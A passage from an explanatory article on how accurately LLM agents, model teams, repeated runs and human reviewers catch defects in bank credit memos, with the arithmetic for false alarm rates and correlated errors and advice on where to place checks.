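Liu then ran the team again with one change. Each agent still judged two requirements but could also see the other four, with a note that other reviewers would judge them. Sonnet's false alarms fell from 15 to 3 and Haiku's from 28 to 15, although the evidence for Haiku is weaker. Qwen3.5 27B's fell from 86 to 71, which could be due to chance, and the smallest model's rose slightly. Haiku and Qwen3.5 27B also caught about two percentage points fewer of the defects than they did in the original team. The agents may have better understood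 what was outside their job, or they may have become more cautious because they knew others were reviewing the memo.

Some of the false alarms would also have been useful to a reader. In 17 of the 28 cases where Haiku's team flagged a correct item, the sentence it quoted contained a defect, but under a different requirement. A person who looked at the sentence might well have found the defect. Liu therefore thinks the measured false alarm rates probably overstate the downside of using a team on the three stronger models.

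### Asking the same agent three times

A team of three makes three calls, so a fair comparison gives the single agent three calls as well. Liu ran the single agent's prompt three times and counted an item as flagged if any run flagged it. This caught more defects than the team did on all four models. On Haiku it caught 92.9%, compared with the team's 87.7%, and its false alarm rate was 2.9%, compared with 2.5%. The difference in false alarm rates was much larger on Qwen3.5 27B, at 17.4% compared with the team's 7.6%.

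By contrast, requiring at least two flags out of three cut Haiku's false alarm rate to 0.3%, compared with 1.3% for a single run, and caught slightly more defects. Three runs used about three times as many tokens as one. Liu hadn't planned most of these comparisons in advance. The repeated runs on the Qwen models also used a setting that makes answers more random, so the results for the two Claude models are easier to interpret.

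A checker can catch most defects and still miss at least one in many memos. Haiku's single agent caught 82.5% of all defects but found every defect in only 174 of the 279 defective memos, or 62%. Three runs with the any-flag rule raised the number of such memos to 234.

The instruction to decide each requirement once also affected the comparison between the single agent and the team. Liu ran both on 100 memos, with and without the instruction. Without it, Qwen3.5 27B's team caught almost no more defects than its single agent, and the team's false alarm rate was 12 percentage points higher, compared with 3.5 points higher with the instruction. Part of the increase came from team calls that ran out of space before giving an answer, but the gap was still 8 points among completed answers. A bank that changes how its checking agents reason should measure both the defects caught and the false alarm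 rate again.

### What Liu's memos leave out

Liu's agents reviewed finished memos in parallel. No later stage used their verdicts, and a flag didn't stop or restart any work. The experiment therefore measured how well a model can judge a short memo, but not how much damage a check between stages would prevent. Liu ran each arrangement once and tested only one way of pairing the requirements, so the exact rates may not apply to other reviews.

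Every defect was an inconsistency within the document. Liu excluded omissions, contradictions of outside facts and questions of judgement, so the test didn't cover mistakes like the chemicals distributor's wrong earnings, which left the memo internally consistent. Sonnet's nearly perfect score suggests that current models can find contradictions in short, simple memos very reliably.

### When most items are correct

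The share of flags that are right depends on how common defects are. It equals cp/(cp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of items that are defective, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. The table applies this formula to 1,000 items, with an illustrative catch rate of 0.9 and false alarm rate of 0.05.

| Share of items with a defect | Defects flagged | Correct items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
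|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, as in Liu's memos | 333 | 32 | 91% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows, but at 2%, correct items are so numerous that even a small false alarm rate produces more false flags than real ones. Liu made the same calculation with the measured rates. At 2%, 56% of the flags from Haiku's single agent would be right, compared with 42% for its team and 87% for the rule that requires two flags out of three. The figure for the single agent on Qwen3.5 9B would be only 7%.

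A bank may accept many false alarms if a missed defect is expensive enough. Suppose the team's catch rate is higher than the single agent's by ΔH and its false alarm rate is higher by ΔF. If p is the defect share, the team has the lower expected cost of errors when a miss costs more than (ΔF/ΔH) × (1 − p)/p times as much as a false alarm. For Haiku, ΔF/ΔH is 0.22, so a miss would need to cost 0.4 times as much as a false alarm at a defect share of 37%, but 11 times as much at 2%. For the two Qwen models, the multiples at 2% are 34 and 38.

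In lending, a miss can easily cost more than that. A false alarm may take a few minutes to clear, while the distributor's wrong earnings hid €50 million of lending above the limit. Even so, Liu found that with a defect share of 2%, at every cost ratio tested, one of the rules based on three runs had a lower expected cost than the team. Requiring two flags was cheapest until a miss cost roughly 15 to 55 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that, it was cheaper to act on any flag.

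### Eight checks in one chain

False alarms accumulate when a memo has to pass several checks. If eight independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of sound memos, 34% of sound memos (1 − 0.95⁸) will be stopped at least once. To bring that down to 5%, the bank would need checks that each wrongly stop only about 0.6% of sound memos.

A check's false alarm rate per figure differs from its rate per memo. If a check examines 20 figures in the standardised accounts and wrongly flags each correct one 5% of the time, it will flag something in 64% of sound accounts. A builder who sees "5%" in a test report needs to know which rate it is.

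Eight checks that each stop 5% of sound memos produce an average of 0.4 false stops per memo, or 400 per 1,000 memos. If each takes 15 minutes to clear, that is 100 hours of staff time, which may be tolerable. The greater danger may be that staff begin to clear flags without looking, including the real ones, if nearly three in four are false, as in the last row of the table.

Extra checks also make it less likely that a defect will get through. If each check independently catches a share c of defects, a defect gets past m checks with probability (1 − c)ᵐ. If c is 0.9, one check lets through 10% of defects, two let through 1% and three 0.1%. This assumes that every check looks for the defect and that whatever made one check miss it doesn't affect the others.

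### Models that miss the same defects

In Liu's results, Haiku's three runs each missed between 17% and 20% of the defects. If the misses had been independent, as the formula assumes, only about 0.6% of the defects would have escaped all three runs. In fact 7.1% did, about 12 times as many. Repeating the check still cut the misses by more than half, but by much less than the formula predicts.

Haiku's false alarms repeated less often across runs. Of the correct items it flagged at least once, it flagged about nine in ten in only one of the three runs, which is why requiring two flags removed so many false alarms. A second run is therefore a good way to check whether a flag is real, but a weaker way to find defects that the first run missed.

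A different model may offer a somewhat more independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, were more likely to make the same mistakes. It also found more shared mistakes among accurate models, so the models a bank would most want to use may be among the least independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that when models judged other models' answers, the errors of judges from different providers were about as closely correlated as those of judges from the same provider. The two findings may differ because of the tasks, since the earlier work measured how often models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same errors. To measure how much the judges'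 errors overlap, a bank would need a set of memos with known defects.

Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of system for judging work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters rather than true blind spots.

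Even a small blind spot shared by all the models limits what extra checks can do. Suppose every model a bank uses misses the same 5% of defects, and each model catches 90% of defects overall. Two checks would then let through 5.3% of defects, instead of the 1% expected if the models' misses were independent, and adding more checks could not bring this below 5%.

A second check is more likely to help if it uses evidence the first didn't have, such as the definition in the credit policy. Asking another model to reread the same memo helps much less.

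### How well people review AI drafts

Banks usually rely on a person as the last check, but research in medicine suggests that people can miss many errors in AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error. Only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

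Fox and colleagues, who cite the same experiment, note that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The language models in their own study were much worse at catching omissions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people and models may miss different things. If so, a person would add more to a model's check than a second model would.

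The evidence from finance is more limited. In a study by He and colleagues, two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the study's documents. Depending on the category of error, they found 44% to 61% of the errors, and 83% to 85% of their flags were right. On the full set, GPT-4o found 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were right. GPT-5, tested on a small English set, found 50%, and 57% of its flags were right.

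Credit officers know far more than second-year students, and their job is to challenge a memo, so they may do much better than either group. But a bank should measure this rather than assume it. It could add known errors to a sample of drafts, count how many the officers find, and remove the rest before anyone approves a loan.

Suppose officers catch a third of defects, as the doctors did. If 100 defects reach them, about 67 will remain in the approved memos. If an earlier check catches 90 of those defects, 10 will reach the officers and about 7 will remain. More than 7 could remain, because the defects that escape the first check may be the hardest for a person to see. Officers might also read less carefully if they know that a memo has already passed several checks.

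### Where to put the checks

A check is most valuable after the chain standardises the accounts, before an error there can reach later stages. The errors that Singh and Pawar planted were also easier to detect just after extraction than in the final report.

Short outputs are probably also easier to check. In He and colleagues' test, the best score combining the catch rate with the share of flags that were correct was 58% to 60% on short research reports and 10% to 17% on long prospectuses and company bylaws. The documents also differed in kind, so length may not explain the whole gap.

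This is also a good point for a human check. A relationship manager or analyst can compare one page of standardised figures with the annual report much more thoroughly than a credit officer can check every number in a finished memo. The reviewer should get a specific question. Asking "Is this the measure of earnings that our policy requires?" would expose the distributor's error, whereas a general request to review the accounts might not.

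Code should check every stage whose output is calculated by a formula or chosen from a fixed list. These checks cost little to run and, if the rules are correct, raise almost no false alarms, so the bank can let a failed check stop the chain.

A model's flag is less certain, so halting the chain at every flag could stop a large share of sound memos. For less serious doubts, the system can attach the flag to the figure and let the work continue until someone reviews it. The bank can also run these checks where defects are more common. If 20% of figures are wrong among companies that report several versions of earnings, 82% of the flags from a check with a catch rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 will be correct, compared with 27% where only 2% of figures are wrong.

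One model, such as a monitoring agent in McKinsey's design, should also read the whole assembled draft for contradictions between sections. In tests by He and colleagues, models did slightly better with a whole document than with separate pieces, because many of the planted errors depended on passages far apart.

The credit officer should receive the remaining flags with a note of what each check compared. An entry for the distributor might read "earnings: digits match page 38, definition not tested". That would direct the officer to the one question the earlier checks had not covered.
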